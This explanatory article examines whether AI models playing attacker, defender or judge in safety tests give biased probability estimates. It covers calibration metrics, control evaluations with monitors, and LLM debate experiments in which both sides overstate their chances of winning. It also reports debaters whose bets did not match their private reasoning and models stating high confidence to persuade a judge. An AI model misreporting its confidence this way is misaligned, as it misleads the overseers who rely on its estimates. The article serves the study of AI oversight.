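# Does playing attacker, defender or judge bias the probability estimates of AI models?

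## The three roles and what a calibrated estimate is

Developers and outside testers check the safety of AI models partly by setting models against one another. One model attacks, another defends, and a third judges whether the attack succeeded. The testers may also ask any of the three to estimate the probability that the attack will work or that a given action will do harm. These estimates can inform decisions about whether a system is safe enough to use. However, a model's role may raise or lower its estimate, so that an attacker and a defender would give different answers even with the same information.

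An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software instead of only writing text. In a test of an agent that manages a company's files, testers might tell one model to get a harmful action through, such as deleting records the company needs. A second model reads the actions as they come in and tries to catch the harmful one. After the run, a third model reads the log and scores the result.

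The attacker, or red team, tries to cause harm. The defender, or blue team, tries to prevent or catch it. The judge, or arbiter, decides whether the attack succeeded. A defender often relies on a monitor, a model that rates the risk of another model's actions or its own. Models or people can fill any of these roles.

The colors come from security exercises between teams of people. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a red team that imitates an adversary's attack on an organization and a blue team that defends the organization's information systems. *White Team* describes the referees, who enforce the rules, score the teams and help settle in advance how to measure the results. Writers on AI safety kept red and blue but usually call the referee a judge.

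One model can hold more than one role. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that work with business software, Haiku served as both attacker and judge in one run. The researchers had a different model, GPT-5.4, rescore 178 of the attempts to check whether Haiku's scores were biased in its own favor.

### Where the roles occur

In red-teaming, the most familiar setting, a person or a model tries to make an AI system misbehave, and a judge decides which attempts worked. Often there is no separate defender, because the system's own training and filters are the defense. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge scores as successful.

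*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that takes the system's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If 13 of 20 attacks get a 1, the attack success rate is 65%. The paper distinguishes this observed rate from the probability that an attack from a defined population actually succeeds, under a correct interpretation of harm. The observed rate can differ from that probability if the testers picked unusual attacks or if the judge makes mistakes. It also changes meaning if the testers tried each goal many times and counted only the best result.

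Control evaluations use the same roles for a different purpose. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model under oversight were trying to defeat them. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety center, contrasts this with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. Testers cannot wait for a model that really is hostile. As UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains, a red team therefore uses stand-in models and simulated environments to find out what would happen if developers deployed one. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

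Debate, the third setting, fits the pattern more loosely. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each debater attacks the other's answer and defends their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists debate among the methods of scalable oversight, which might let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems.

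Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran one version of this with people in all the roles and another with GPT-4 as the debater. The debaters had read a long science fiction story that the judge had not. The judge saw a question about the story with two possible answers, read the debaters' arguments and short quotations, and gave a probability for each answer in every round. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The adviser had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

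The scoring in that experiment gave judges and debaters different incentives. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that judges do best on average by stating what they believe. Leaving aside the penalty for length, a judge who believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a score of about −0.88 by saying 70%, and about −1.10 by exaggerating to 90%. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so debaters gained by raising that probability and were not rewarded for estimating their own chances accurately.

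### What each role may have to estimate

Testers can ask an attacker how likely its attack is to succeed, or how likely the defender is to notice it. They can ask a defender how likely it is to detect an attack, or how likely an action is to cause harm. Casper and Mindermann describe a proposal in which a guard model would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks its safety specifications, and would block actions that seem too risky. A judge may have to estimate how likely it is that an attack worked or that an answer is true, and a debater may have to estimate its chance of winning.

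These are different events that are easy to confuse. Success and detection are not exact opposites, because an attack can fail unnoticed through the attacker's own mistake, and a monitor can raise the alarm after the damage is done. An attacker who gives a 60% chance of success and a defender who gives a 60% chance of detection may therefore not disagree. Similarly, a debater who has read the story may know that their answer is false and still reasonably expect to win three times in ten. A fair comparison between roles requires everyone to estimate the same event, defined the same way.

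It also needs a way to determine what happened that does not depend on anyone's estimate. If a judge forecasts that an attack will work and then rules on whether it did, the same mistake can affect both the forecast and the ruling, making the forecast look more accurate than it is.

### Why ratings and verdicts are not yet probabilities

Many monitors rate the risk of an action from 0 to 10. A 7 may only mean that the action looks worse than one rated 6, not that it has a 70% chance of being harmful. To turn the rating into a probability, someone has to collect many actions rated 7 and find what fraction were harmful.

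Medical researchers do this routinely with points-based scores. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) reports the share of patients who had the outcome at each value of the score. Higher scores went with higher rates across the datasets, apart from one small reversal at the bottom of one scale, where there were few patients. The scores can therefore be used to rank patients by risk, and the observed rates show what probability each value corresponds to.

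Even then, the conversion holds only for conditions like those of the original count. Suppose half of the actions in a test are harmful, but only one in a thousand actions in ordinary use is. A rating of 7 would then usually correspond to a much lower chance of harm in ordinary use, because far more of the actions that look suspicious would be innocent.

A yes/no verdict carries even less information. A judge who is 51% sure and a judge who is 99% sure may both answer "yes." To get around this, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models check their own solutions to mathematics problems and recorded the probability each model assigned to the word "yes" before it produced a verdict. This number is between 0 and 1, but it is not necessarily a calibrated probability that the solution is right. Gulati and Wunder needed it only to decide which solutions to review first, and any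 rescaling that keeps the order would give the same result.

Numbers that do look like probabilities may need correction too. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system that checks what AI agents plan to do with their tools, trained a model to score the risk of each plan. The model's raw probabilities were unreliable, but fitting a curve from its scores to known outcomes, a method called Platt scaling, brought them much closer to the observed frequencies on 128 test cases.

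### How to measure calibration

An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the events to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and no single forecast can show it, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time.

Researchers use several measures, and each captures something different. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used all four measures below when they asked models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a coding task would succeed.

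Overconfidence is the mean stated probability of one's own success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. This measure is simple, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance and ten others a 90% chance, and half of each group happen, the mean forecast and the actual rate are both 50%. Overconfidence is then zero, although the forecasts are badly wrong.

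Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. It sorts the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. For the forecaster just described, the gap is 40 percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.40. A perfectly calibrated set of forecasts has an ECE of zero.

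The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

Discrimination is an estimator's ability to tell successes from failures, which none of these measures isolates. The usual measure of it is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A tie counts as one half (Gulati and Wunder), so an estimator that gives every case the same number gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking gets 1.

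AUROC also has a weakness: it averages over the whole ranking, while a defender with time to review only one action in twenty cares mostly about the top of the list. In one experiment, Gulati and Wunder compared the model's "yes" score with a second score computed from the model's internal activity. They could not establish a difference in AUROC. But when they reviewed only the most doubtful 5% of answers, they caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors using the second score.

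### An example with ten attacks

Suppose a red team makes ten attacks and four succeed. Before the attacks, the attacker gives each one an 80% chance of success, the defender gives each 20%, and the judge gives each 40%.

| Role | Stated chance of success | Actual rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Defender | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
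| Judge | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

For the attacker, each of the four successes adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the six failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 4.00, and dividing by ten gives 0.40. The same steps give 0.28 for the defender and 0.24 for the judge.

Both opponents were overconfident. The attacker put the chance of a successful attack at 80%, but only 40% of attacks succeeded, so its estimate was 40 percentage points too high. The defender put the same chance at 20%, which was 20 points too low, meaning that it expected to stop 80% of attacks but stopped only 60%.

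The judge is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score. But each role gave the same probability to the attacks that succeeded and the attacks that failed, so all three have an AUROC of 0.5. Anyone who knew that about four in ten such attacks succeed could have matched the judge without looking at any of them, so calibration does not show that an estimator can tell which attacks will succeed.

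Estimates can also rank outcomes well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose the attacker had given 90% to the four attacks that worked and 70% to the six that failed. The ranking would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the Brier score would be about 0.30, which is worse than the judge's. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens patients for diabetes risk, is a milder, real example. It ranked patients usefully, with an AUROC of 0.737, but its raw probabilities averaged about 21% when only about 6% of the patients developed the disease within a year. After recalibration its Brier score was 0.054, which is much lower than the scores in the table but only slightly better than the 0.056 or so it would have scored by giving every patient a 6% chance. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between settings where the event is common and settings where it is rare.

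Ten attacks are also too few to establish much. If each attack had a 20% chance of success, as the defender thought, and the attacks were independent, four or more would still succeed in about one in eight such tests. The attacker's estimate of 80% is less plausible, because four or fewer would then succeed in less than one in a hundred such tests.

Even if a much larger test found the same pattern, with the attacker's and defender's estimates 60 points apart on the same attacks, their roles might not be the cause. The attacker knows its own plan, while the defender may know more about the safeguards, and estimators with different information can disagree without either being biased. Role-induced bias is a systematic difference between estimates of the same event that the assigned role itself causes. The question is whether AI models show this bias when they attack, defend or judge, and how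 to distinguish it from a difference in what they know.

No study seems to have put models in all three roles and asked each for the probability of the same event. The indirect evidence includes studies of models that predict whether they will win an argument, models that review work after being told to look for faults, and people who make forecasts after being assigned a side.

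## How a role could bias an estimate, and how to detect it

An attacker and a defender can disagree about an attack's chance of success for at least five reasons. They may have different information. Each may have chosen the plan that looked best, and it often overrates such a plan. Either may gain from reporting an estimate it does not believe, or may have convinced itself of its own side's case. Each may also have looked only for the evidence its role called for. The last four can make estimates wrong on average, but having different information is not a bias.

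### Different information

Two people who reason in the same way can disagree without either making a mistake, because they have seen different things. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example with three possible states of the world, a, b and c. One person cannot rule any of them out and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so this person puts the chance of "b or c" at 1/2. The other starts with the same probabilities but has ruled out c. Since a is still twice as likely as b, this person puts the chance of "b or c" at 1/3.

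If opponents in a safety test compared estimates, their disagreement should end, because each estimate is evidence of what its owner knows. The economist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this in 1976. People who start from the same probabilities must hold equal estimates once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020, *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*). Opponents in a safety test usually do not see each other's estimates, so the theorem does not rule out honest disagreement between them.

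But differences in information can explain only so much disagreement. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that if an event happens with frequency p, the average gap between two calibrated forecasters is at most 2p(1 − p). The gap reaches this limit when one forecaster knows only the base rate and the other knows every outcome in advance. If half of all attacks succeed, for example, the first always says 50% and the second says 0% or 100%, so they are always 50 points apart. In the earlier example of ten attacks, 40% succeeded and the attacker and defender were 60 points apart. The limit for that success rate is 48 points, so if the 60-point gap persisted over many attacks, differences in information alone could not explain it.

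### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose an attacker has ten plans, each with a true 30% chance of success. The attacker estimates each plan's chance separately. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The attacker then picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average that estimate will be about 45%, although the plan is no better than the other nine.

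*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that selection causes it even when the individual estimates are unbiased. With normally distributed errors, the highest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, which here is 15.4 points. The excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and 1.03 with four, so each added plan increases the error, but by less than the one before.

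The plans do not have to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write e for a plan's estimated chance and v for its true chance, and compare the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best:

e(chosen) − v(chosen) ≥ e(chosen) − v(best) ≥ e(best) − v(best)

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true chance than the best one, and the second holds because the attacker chose the plan with the highest estimate. The last difference is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so on average the attacker overrates its chosen plan or, at best, rates it correctly.

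The effect shrinks when the plans differ in their true chances, because the attacker is then more likely to pick the best one. If three plans have true chances of 20%, 30% and 40%, the attacker overrates its choice by 5.4 points, compared with 8.5 points if all three are equal. The original paper gave 2.2 points instead of 5.4 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The effect also shrinks when the plans share the same errors. An attacker that misjudges the defender's monitor may misjudge all its plans in the same direction, and choosing among them then adds little error.

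A defender choosing among defenses makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose it has ten defenses, every attack plan has a 30% chance of beating each one, and its estimation errors are as large as the attacker's. It picks the defense that seems to let the fewest attacks through, and on average it puts the attacker's chance at about 15%. The attacker then estimates its own chance of winning at 45%, and the defender estimates its own at 85%. These add up to 130%, although neither had a motive to exaggerate.

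People seem to make this mistake. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a *Psychological Science* paper, reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. The bias was larger when there were more options, when they were close in value and when their values were more uncertain. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* distinguishes the selection account from motivated reasoning by timing. If selection causes the bias, people should overrate the option they go on to choose even before they choose it, when they have no decision to justify. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) derives a similar result for rational agents who start with different opinions, since each tends to choose the action whose chances of success it overrates.

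Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with the probabilities expected beforehand. Suppose an attacker's plans are known to have true chances of success that average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its estimation errors have the same standard deviation. Each estimate should then move halfway back toward 30%, so 45% becomes 37.5%. Ben-Haim points out that it is hard in practice to know what those starting probabilities should be. An easier solution in an experiment is for the testers to pick the plan at random instead of letting the attacker choose.

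### Incentives to misreport

An attacker or defender may also hold an accurate belief but report a different probability. A proper scoring rule, like the one for judges in the debate experiment, is meant to prevent this. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines such a rule as strictly proper if the honest report scores better on average than any other.

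The Brier score is an example. Someone who believes that an event has probability q, but reports r, expects a penalty of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is 2(r − q), which is zero only when r equals q, so the honest report gives the smallest expected penalty.

This argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that stated probabilities can also depend on the forecaster's other stakes in the event. *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) finds, in theory and in experiments, that a financial stake can distort the reports of risk-averse people even under a proper scoring rule.

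A role's incentives can bias a forecast for or against the forecaster's own side. Suppose a red team earns a bonus if its attack succeeds and a smaller payment for an accurate forecast. If its members dislike risk, they may understate their chances, so that the forecasting payment partly makes up for the lost bonus if the attack fails. But a red team that wants its client to take a weakness seriously has a reason to overstate its chances, and so does a defender whose employer wants to release the product.

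A model's incentive to misreport may come from its instructions or from what its training rewarded. For example, a model told to convince a judge may state high confidence to be more persuasive. One check is to ask the model for its estimate privately and explain that the answer will not affect the result. If the model was only misreporting, its private estimate should be less biased, provided it accepts the explanation.

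### Self-persuasion and one-sided search

A private estimate will not help if the debater has come to believe its own case. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because this helps them deceive others, since someone who sincerely believes a false claim gives fewer signs of lying. If a debater deceives itself in the same way, its private estimate would be biased too, and a reward for accuracy might not correct the bias.

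People can also persuade themselves without wanting to convince anyone. In coherence-based reasoning, people adjust how they read each piece of evidence until most of it fits one conclusion. A lawyer leaning toward one side may start to find an ambiguous document helpful and a hostile witness unreliable. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) notes that earlier researchers found a bias that continued after people gave up their role, and with it any motive to distort their view. That fits coherence-based reasoning better than a continuing wish to win, so Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" or "motivated reasoning."

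A language model may persuade itself in a simpler way, because an argument it has just written becomes part of the input to its next estimate. To detect this, testers could ask the model for a probability before and after it writes the argument, then show the finished argument to a fresh copy of the model with no role. If the fresh copy's estimate shifts as much, the text is causing the shift, regardless of who wrote it.

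One-sided search changes which evidence a model finds but doesn't change how it interprets the evidence it already has. A model told to look for faults will find more of them than a neutral reader would, including some that don't matter. Its estimate doesn't have to be biased, because the model could adjust for how hard it looked.

Suppose half of all software patches are correct. A fault-finder reports an apparent fault in 90% of the bad patches and 60% of the correct ones, so its report should lower the chance that a patch is correct only from 50% to 40%. A neutral reader reports faults in 50% of the bad patches and 5% of the correct ones, so its report should lower the chance to about 9%. A fault-finder that treats its own report like a neutral reader's will be far too pessimistic about the patch. An attacker that looks only for weaknesses may be too optimistic about its attack if it doesn't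 account for not having looked for safeguards.

### The complement test

Calibration provides a test that works even if the opponents have different information. In any set of contests that each have one winner and one loser, the mean win probabilities stated by two calibrated opponents must add up to 100%.

A calibrated attacker wins 30% of the contests in which it gives itself a 30% chance of winning. The same holds for every other probability it states, so its mean stated probability over all the contests equals the share it wins. Likewise, a calibrated defender's mean equals the share the defender wins. Every contest has exactly one winner, so the two shares add up to 100%, and the two means must therefore add up to 100% as well.

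For example, if a calibrated attacker gives itself 30% in 60 contests and 80% in another 40, it wins 18 of the first group and 32 of the second. It therefore wins 50 of the 100 contests, and its mean estimate is also 50%. If X is the stated probability of an event A, calibration means that P(A | X) = X, and averaging both sides gives P(A) = E[X]. Arieli and colleagues describe the same principle for someone who updates a prior probability on new information. The average of the updated probabilities must equal the prior. Better information can spread the estimates toward 0% and 100%, but it cannot raise their mean.

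The mean estimates of winning from two calibrated opponents add up to 100% only if every contest has a winner and a loser. If a contest can end in a draw, they will add up to less. There is also no fixed total if one side estimates the chance of success and the other the chance of detection, or if they estimate different contests.

If the total is not 100%, and there are enough contests to rule out chance, at least one side is miscalibrated. The total does not reveal the cause, since the attacker and defender who chose among ten options reached 130% through selection alone. A total of 100% does not prove that both sides are calibrated either, because their errors can cancel. If half of the attacks succeed, but the attacker puts its chance of winning at 70% and the defender puts its own at 30%, the total is 100% even though both are wrong by 20 points.

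Many models fail this kind of test even when they have no role. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether someone would pass an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes. On average, the sum of the two answers exceeded 100% by 4 to 17 points for 14 of the models, and fell short by about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model repeated the probability correctly when the scenario stated it.

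Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% "optimistic," but a tendency to overrate whichever event the question names would give the same total, so the sum alone cannot show that a model favors good outcomes. In a test of opposed roles, two copies of a model could therefore total 110% because of how the questions are worded. Testers can avoid this problem by asking both sides the same question, such as "What is the probability that the attack succeeds?" They can also measure the model's total when it has no role and use that as the baseline.

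### How often both sides can be confident

Two calibrated opponents can both give themselves at least a 75% chance of winning a single contest if each has evidence that the other lacks, but this cannot happen very often.

A calibrated attacker loses at most a quarter of the contests in which it gives itself at least a 75% chance of winning, so these losses make up at most a quarter of all contests. The same is true of a calibrated defender. When both sides are this confident, one of them loses, so this can happen in at most a quarter plus a quarter, or 50%, of all contests. This limit follows from an inequality that Burdzy and Pitman use in their proof.

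Accounting for overlap gives a tighter limit. Let s be the share of contests in which both are confident. The share in which the attacker is confident and the share in which the defender is confident add up to at most 1 + s, because only the contests in s are counted twice. At most a quarter of these are losses, so the losses add up to at most (1 + s)/4. One side loses each contest in which both are confident, so s is at most (1 + s)/4, which means it is at most one third.

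Calibrated opponents can reach this limit, as these 300 contests show:

| Contests | Attacker's stated chance of winning | Defender's stated chance of winning | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 75% | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 75% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0% | 75% | 0 | 100 |

The attacker gives itself a 75% chance of winning in 200 contests and wins 150 of them, and a 0% chance in the other 100 and wins none. The attacker and the defender are both perfectly calibrated, yet in a third of the contests each is confident that it will win.

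A single contest in which both sides are confident therefore doesn't prove bias if they have different information. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, call such a debate a logical impossibility, which is too strong. However, they found it in 61.7% of the debates between different models, well above either limit. If the two sides have exactly the same information and both use it fully, their win probabilities should add up to 100% in every contest.

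### Why random assignment helps

Often nobody knows the true probability of an event, and there may be only one case, so nobody can check calibration. Random assignment can still reveal a bias. Suppose testers give 200 people the same description of an attack and toss a coin to decide whether each person will argue for the attacker or the defender. The two groups should start with similar knowledge, abilities and opinions on average. If the attackers then put the probability of success at 60% and the defenders at 40%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the roles must have caused it.

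If the two sides' average estimates differ, they cannot both be right, because everyone received the same information and the event has only one true probability given that information. Spamann uses this reasoning in an experiment with law students. It does not work when people choose their own side, because someone who already expects the defense to hold may prefer to work for the defender.

Random assignment does not show which side is wrong. If the true chance is 50%, both groups in the example are off by 10 points. If it is 40%, only the attackers are biased. If it is 70%, both groups are too low, and the attacker's role has partly offset some other error. Spamann makes the same point about lawyers. A neutral group helps show which role moved people further, but it may have errors of its own, so its average is not necessarily correct even if it falls between those of the two sides.

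The method also measures the effects of anything that comes with the role. If attackers receive a manual on the system's weaknesses after the coin toss, or may search for more evidence, the gap will include the effect of that extra information. To measure the effect of the role alone, testers have to give every role the same information.

Testers can give fresh copies of the same model the same case in every role, which they can't do with a person, who would remember having argued for one side. They can then compare the estimates case by case instead of relying on two groups being similar. Since a model may answer differently each time, they should ask several copies in each role.

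### Uniform shift and added signal

A role that clearly changes a model's estimates may not make them more informative. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish a uniform shift, where the role moves all the estimates up or down together, from added signal, where the estimates separate successes from failures better than they did without the role.

Suppose a neutral reviewer gives each of ten patches an 80% chance of being correct, but only four are. Two other reviewers, A and B, are told to look for faults. A gives every patch 60%. B gives the four correct patches 75% and the six faulty ones 50%.

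| Reviewer | Mean estimate | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| A (uniform shift) | 60% | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B (added signal) | 60% | 0.175 | 1 | 0 |

Both fault-finders halve the neutral reviewer's overconfidence, from 40 points to 20. But Reviewer A has learned nothing about which patches are faulty. Recalibration would turn both the neutral reviewer's 80% and Reviewer A's 60% into 40%, so the instruction to look for faults has gained nothing that a simple correction could not. Reviewer B's numbers can tell the good patches from the bad ones. (The perfect score after recalibration is possible only because the example uses the same ten patches to make the correction and to test it.)

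Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one. This can undo a shift, because each shifted probability still corresponds to one original probability. But recalibration can't distinguish between patches that received the same probability. The neutral reviewer gave all ten patches 80%, so any correction must give them all the same new number.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove a version of this for a simplified model in which two agents take turns to report a probability. They let the reported probability differ from the correct one in two ways:

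report = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(previous report − ½)

Here p is the correct probability given what the agent knows. A value of c above 1 makes the report too extreme, and λ measures how far the agent is pulled toward the other agent's report. For instance, with c = 1.5 and λ = 0, the agent reports a correct 60% as 65% and a correct 70% as 80%. Shi and colleagues show that someone who sees both reports and has enough past outcomes to learn from can recover p exactly. The same holds for any other distortion in which different probabilities always lead to different reports when the previous report is the same.

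This last condition can fail in practice, as when a model gives estimates of 99% for almost everything and so loses distinctions that no correction can restore. A correction also has to account for whatever influenced the distortion. If attackers overstate an attack's chances and defenders understate them, a single correction curve fitted to both would be wrong for both, so each role needs its own.

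To find out which kind of change a role has caused, researchers can compare how far the estimates moved on successes and on failures. Kaddour and colleagues did this for reviewers told to look for bugs, and the answer depended on the model. But the comparison can mislead. If a role turns 90% into 81% for every success and 60% into 36% for every failure, the estimates for failures have moved further, but squaring all the old estimates would give the same numbers. Researchers should therefore also check the AUROC, which no such rescaling can change.

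### A direct test of the three roles

A direct test would put the same model in the attacker's, defender's and judge's roles, with the same events and information in each. Testers could keep the events the same by recording the attacks first. In the example of the agent that manages a company's files, they would run several hundred attempts to delete important records, stop each recording before the outcome is clear, and then show it to fresh copies of the model.

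Three copies of the model would play attacker, defender and judge, and a fourth would have no role. All four would answer the same question once after the roles are assigned and again after doing some work: what is the probability that this attempt deletes the records? For that work, the attacker might argue that the attempt will succeed, the defender might argue that it will fail, and the judge might write a provisional ruling. The copy with no role would write a summary of similar length, so that any change in its estimate would show the effect of spending more time on the case.

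The neutral condition matters because a model's viewpoint can change its judgments even when the text stays the same. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, either as that person or as an outside observer. They expected persuasion less often as observers. The observer's view also made most patterns in their judgments more like people's, but made at least one less like people's.

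The testers could establish the outcomes independently by checking whether the records were still in the database. No copy should see the outcome before giving its last estimate.

Changing one part of the design at a time would then help to separate the five explanations:

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | Give each role the information it would normally have | The gap is larger than with identical information |
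| Selection | Let attackers and defenders choose their own plans, instead of assigning plans at random | Both become more hopeful about the plans they choose |
| Incentives to misreport | Compare private estimates with estimates that the judge will see | The gap is smaller in private |
| Self-persuasion | Compare estimates from before and after the model argues its side | The gap grows, even in private |
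| One-sided search | Let each role look for more evidence, then show what it found to a neutral copy | The gap grows after the search, and the neutral copy moves in the same direction |

These comparisons would be imperfect. For instance, a model may doubt that its estimate is really private, and a model that has argued its side may have noticed new facts while doing so. Using recorded attacks also makes the test less realistic, because the attacker judges an attempt it did not make. Testers could add a smaller set of live attacks to see whether the results change.

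Detecting a gap between the roles' estimates would take fewer attacks than finding out which role is right. Suppose the difference between the attacker's and defender's estimates varies from attack to attack with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. About 50 attacks would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points. But if about 40% of attacks succeed, a success rate estimated from 50 attacks would have a margin of error of almost 14 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 370 attacks.

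## Experiments in which models argue opposite sides

In the closest published experiment to this test, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate in pairs, arguing opposite sides. They asked only the debaters for forecasts, and each estimated its own chance of winning. In debates between different models, the average estimate was 73% after the first round and 83% after the last, although only half of all debaters can win.

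### The debates and the bets

The debates covered six motions. In each debate, one model argued for the motion (the proposition) and another against it (the opposition) over three rounds. After every round, each debater bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory, and Prasad and Nguyen treated the bet as its stated chance of winning. A jury of AI models chose the winner.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates under each of four conditions. Models faced a different model in one condition and a copy of themselves in the other three. In one of the copy conditions, the debaters learned that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, they had to show their bets to the opponent. Bets were private in all other conditions.

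| Condition | Mean bet after the opening round | Mean bet after the last round | Total for both sides at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 167% |
| Copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150% |
| Copy, told that the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114% |
| Copy, public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 148% |

Each mean covers both sides, so doubling it gives the total for the complement test. For calibrated debaters, that total would be 100%. Differences in the debaters' information cannot explain a total of 167%, and both had heard every speech by the end anyway.

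Chance is not a plausible explanation either. However widely calibrated debaters' bets varied, their mean over 60 independent debates would have a standard error of at most 6.5 points. The mean closing bet for different models was 33 points too high. The debates were not fully independent, since the same ten models and six motions recurred, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of five standard errors.

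Mean confidence rose by 7 to 11 points during the debates in every condition, which is itself a sign of bias. A speech that improves the proposition's chances must reduce the opposition's by the same amount, so when one side becomes more confident, the other should become less so.

The totals also show how much the two sides disagreed about a single event. If both debaters give themselves an 83% chance of winning, the opposition is giving the proposition a 17% chance, so they disagree by 66 points about the proposition's chances. The average disagreement is the average total minus 100. It was 50 points between copies of one model given the same speeches.

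### When both sides were confident

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides put their chance of winning above 75%. With so few debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 73%. The excess over the simpler limit of one half could therefore be chance, but the whole interval is well above the tighter limit of one third.

The confident bets in these same debates were too high. Both sides bet above 75% in 37 debates, and only one side did in another 19, which makes 93 such bets. Each of the 37 debates had one loser, so at most 56 of the 93 bets can have won, even if every lone confident debater won. The success rate was therefore at most about 60%, while the debaters had all put their chances above 75%.

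None of this depends on whether the jury chose the better debater. The jury was a poor measure of debating skill. Of the 60 debates, it was unanimous in only 38.3%, and the opposition won 71.7%. If each side had an even chance of winning, a split that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand sets of 60 debates. The motions may have been harder to defend than to attack, or the jury may have preferred the opposition for some other reason.

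A debater who knew about this tilt could reasonably have bet 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, but the two bets would still have averaged 50%. The tilt matters more for the copies that were told their odds were even. If a jury would have favored the opposition in those debates too, those odds were correct only as an average across the two sides. The opposition would then have had good reason to bet higher, and the proposition to bet lower by the same amount.

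### Whether the bets were beliefs

The debaters may not have believed the numbers they bet. Prasad and Nguyen's betting rule rewarded high stakes, unlike a proper scoring rule. A simple even-money bet shows the problem. Someone who stakes b points and wins with probability p gains, on average,

b × p − b × (1 − p) = b(2p − 1)

A debater that puts its chance of winning even slightly above one half does best to bet the maximum. At exactly one half, every bet has the same expected gain, so two copies of a model could both bet 75% while believing the odds were even. Prasad and Nguyen also found that a debater's private reasoning sometimes didn't match its bet.

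A debater that exaggerates to intimidate its opponent should bet more when the opponent can see the bet. But the bets of copies that bet publicly rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, almost the same as the bets of copies that bet privately, which suggests that they weren't exaggerating to intimidate their opponents.

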